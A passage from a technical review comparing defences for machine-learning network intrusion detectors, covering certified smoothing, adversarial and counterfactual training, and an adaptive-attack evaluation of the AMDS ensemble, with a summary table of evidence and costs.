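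The score also treats the source address and source port as fixed, although an attacker can often use another machine or port. The scores are easy to compute, but developers should retrain the detector after removing features. When elShehaby and Matrawy instead replaced the high- and medium-scoring features with constants in an already trained support vector machine, its F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.442 on one dataset. Adjusting its alarm threshold and probabilities recovered most of the loss.

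### Certified smoothing and its radius

Certified smoothing provides a guarantee without hand-written rules. A program adds random noise to a flow's features many times, and the detector's answer is the label that occurs most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has probability $p>1/2$. Then no change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, whoever designs it. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.90$, the radius $R$ is 0.32.

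Kai Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS: Local Robustness Certification for Deep Learning based Traffic Analysis Systems*, adapted smoothing to traffic, where features differ widely in scale and meaning. Ahmad and Ahmed's feature-selection method, also called BARS, is a different method. Flood and colleagues applied Wang's BARS to a detector trained with rules and got a certified region wider than the features' entire range. Nearly all the noise had pushed values below zero, and clipping them back to the valid range left the decisions unchanged. Flood and colleagues say BARS works as intended in more general settings.

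A guarantee in terms of feature values also doesn't directly cover what an attacker does to packets. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, focuses instead on padding, delays and inserted dummy packets.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as the sizes of outgoing packets. The detectors are two eight-billion-parameter language models that read a flow's features as text. Li counts a flow as certified only if the label is correct and the radius is large enough.

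Li certified 55% of flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with one model and 69% with another, at a radius that covers a change of 0.05 in every controllable feature at once. The models reached 65% and 100% on HIKARI-2021, but only 3% and 4% on RT-IoT2022, a dataset from internet-connected devices. Training with a larger number of noisy copies raised certified accuracy on RT-IoT2022 to 69% and 76%, although these figures appear to use a smaller radius.

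The main requirement was to train the model on the kind of noise used for certification. Limiting the noise to features the attacker controls mattered less. For one model on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Li certified 76% of flows with noise on the controllable features and 4% with noise on all features, but the model had trained only with the first kind of noise. When the training noise matched the certification noise in both cases, the advantage on that dataset shrank to between 4 and 19 points. Noise on a random set of features did about as well as noise on the controllable ones, to within two points on average.

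The guarantee assumes that every other feature stays the same, but padding a packet may also change the flow's byte rate, which Li does not count as directly controllable. It also covers only small changes. With Li's 200 noisy copies and $\sigma=0.25$, the radius cannot exceed about 0.46, so the guarantee does not cover switching a TCP flag, which changes that feature by 1. Changing Patator's connection setting, which more than doubled the packets from the server, would probably be well outside the guarantee too.

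Finally, smoothing does not remove shortcuts, because it averages over values close to the observed $S$, whereas marginalisation ignores the observed value. Suppose the detector that follows $S$ raises an alarm when $S$ is above 0.5, and a developer smooths it with $\sigma=0.25$. A flow with $S=1$ or $S=0$ keeps its label in 97.7% of noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of 0.5. The detector then has 95% certified accuracy in the laboratory at any radius below 0.5. An attacker can still defeat it by changing $S$ from 1 to 0, and it remains only 50% accurate on a new network.

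Li also disagrees with elShehaby and Matrawy about the destination port, which Li treats as the attacker's choice and they treat as fixed. Both views can be right, because an infected device can contact its controller on almost any port, whereas someone guessing SSH passwords must use the port where the server listens. A single list of features an attacker can control therefore cannot suit every attack.

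Certification is far too slow for live traffic, although a smaller detector would be faster. Li needed 220 predictions per flow, and certifying 120 to 168 flows at three noise levels took one to two hours on a powerful graphics processor.

### Adversarial training and counterfactuals

Adversarial training adds altered flows to the training data with their original labels. It can work well against the attacks that produced those flows. elShehaby and Matrawy used it to cut the success rates of their two feature-row attacks to 0.8% and 3.9%. Flood and colleagues' method is also a form of adversarial training, but it takes altered flows from the regions described by the rules, which may be why it helped on another dataset when training on small changes did not.

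Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues (2026), in *From Hardening to Understanding*, compared ordinary adversarial training with counterfactual augmentation. A counterfactual is a nearby version of a flow that the trained model $M$ labels differently. For each flow $x$, a program looks for

$$\min_{x'}\lVert x'-x\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(x')\neq M(x)\text{ and }x'\text{ feasible},$$

where the distance is the sum of the absolute changes. The developer adds $x'$ to the training data with the original flow's label. Adversarial training used changes of at most 0.01 per feature on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not they changed the model's decision.

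Counterfactuals helped most with rare attacks in NSL-KDD. F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.31 for attempts to gain access remotely and from 0.12 to 0.17 for attempts to gain administrator rights. On CIC-IDS2017 the results were mixed:

- Counterfactuals did best on port scans (0.87) and Slowloris (0.40).
- Adversarial training did best on FTP password guessing (0.97) and a denial-of-service tool called GoldenEye (0.44).
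- The original model did best on another such tool, Slowhttptest (0.47).

All the results come from one split and one random seed, so small differences mean little.

Al-Essa and colleagues report these scores on unaltered traffic, so the scores do not show which method resists evasion better. The NSL-KDD test set contains 16 attack types missing from the training set, so it partly tests detection of new attacks, but neither dataset provided a test on a different network.

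They also found that counterfactuals changed which features the model relied on. On CIC-IDS2017, it relied more on packet sizes, which they consider closely tied to malicious behaviour. But the packet sizes in that dataset include those of the nearly identical 11,595-byte replies to denial-of-service attacks, so the model may have replaced one shortcut with another.

In the two-feature example, counterfactuals can help while the detector follows the shortcut, $S$. The smallest change that reverses its decision is to switch $S$, so the program produces the copies needed to remove the shortcut's weight. If the developer repeated the procedure, the program would switch $B$, the real evidence, and the next detector would learn to ignore it. No one can tell from a model's decisions which feature is the shortcut, so someone has to decide which changes leave the true label intact.

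### A defence tested against two adaptive attacks

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, tested their defence against attackers who know its design. The defence combines six classifiers and gives each flow a suspicion score based on how uncertain their predictions are, how much those predictions differ and how far the flow lies from benign traffic. When the score is high, the system predicts the type of manipulation and gives more weight to the classifiers that perform best against it.

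Against seven non-adaptive attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the defence averaged 84.8% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary ensemble of the same classifiers. The gain came from two attacks that added random noise or a fixed offset to each feature. Against the other five attacks, the defence was slightly less accurate on average than the ordinary ensemble, and on unaltered traffic accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.3%.

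The two adaptive attacks were designed to cause errors while keeping the suspicion score low. One started from benign flows and used random search directions, while the other used estimated gradients and started from flows already altered by FGSM. Neither attack succeeded more than 4.2% of the time, and neither lowered the suspicion score at all. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that lowering all the warning signs at once could make it harder to cause an error.

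A likelier explanation is that the attacks were weak. The ordinary ensemble was 97.9% and 95.8% accurate against them, compared with 96.1% and 94.4% for the defended system. Because the attacks barely harmed the undefended model, the defended system's accuracy against them is poor evidence that the defence works. The defended system also labelled only 5.0% and 3.1% of the adaptively altered flows as suspicious, although Olukola and Rahimi had set the threshold to flag 10% of unaltered validation flows.

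Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that testing against two attacks does not establish robustness. Tramèr and colleagues' experience with other defences suggests that a different attack might succeed. Olukola and Rahimi also altered only feature rows, so even a successful attack might not have corresponded to real traffic.

They retrained the system on UNSW-NB15, so that experiment does not test performance on a new network. The system's advantage under attack disappeared on this dataset, with 52.7% accuracy compared with 52.9% for the ordinary ensemble. They attribute this to the larger number of features, because the same change to each feature adds up to a stronger attack.

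### The evidence side by side

In this table, a shift means a different dataset, network or period, and an adaptive attack means one designed against the finished detector.

| Method | Evidence under shift | Evidence under adaptive attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting shortcuts | Gains from negligible to large | None found | Finding the shortcuts; possible loss of real evidence |
| Replacing ports with ranges | F1 below 0.3 on two other networks | One query-based attack on 100 feature rows per detector | Loss of detail |
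| Frequency-domain mixing | Large gains in some laboratory tests, mostly modest on real networks | None found | Extra training; often more false alarms |
| Marginalisation | None for intrusion detection | None found | Many predictions per flow |
| Expert rules with verification | Large gains on two test sets that share benign traffic | None that exploits the rules | Hand-written rules; small models |
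| Perturb-ability score | None | None; unchanged attacks stopped working | Very low |
| Certified smoothing | None | Guarantee against any attack within a small radius | Hundreds of predictions per flow |
| Adversarial training with small changes | Almost no gain in Flood and colleagues' control | Little benefit in Maiorca and colleagues' test on Flash malware | Generating altered flows and retraining |
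| Counterfactual augmentation | Some gains on a test set with new attack types, from a single run | None | Searching for counterfactuals and retraining |
| AMDS | None | Two weak attacks on feature rows | Six classifiers; lower accuracy on unaltered traffic |
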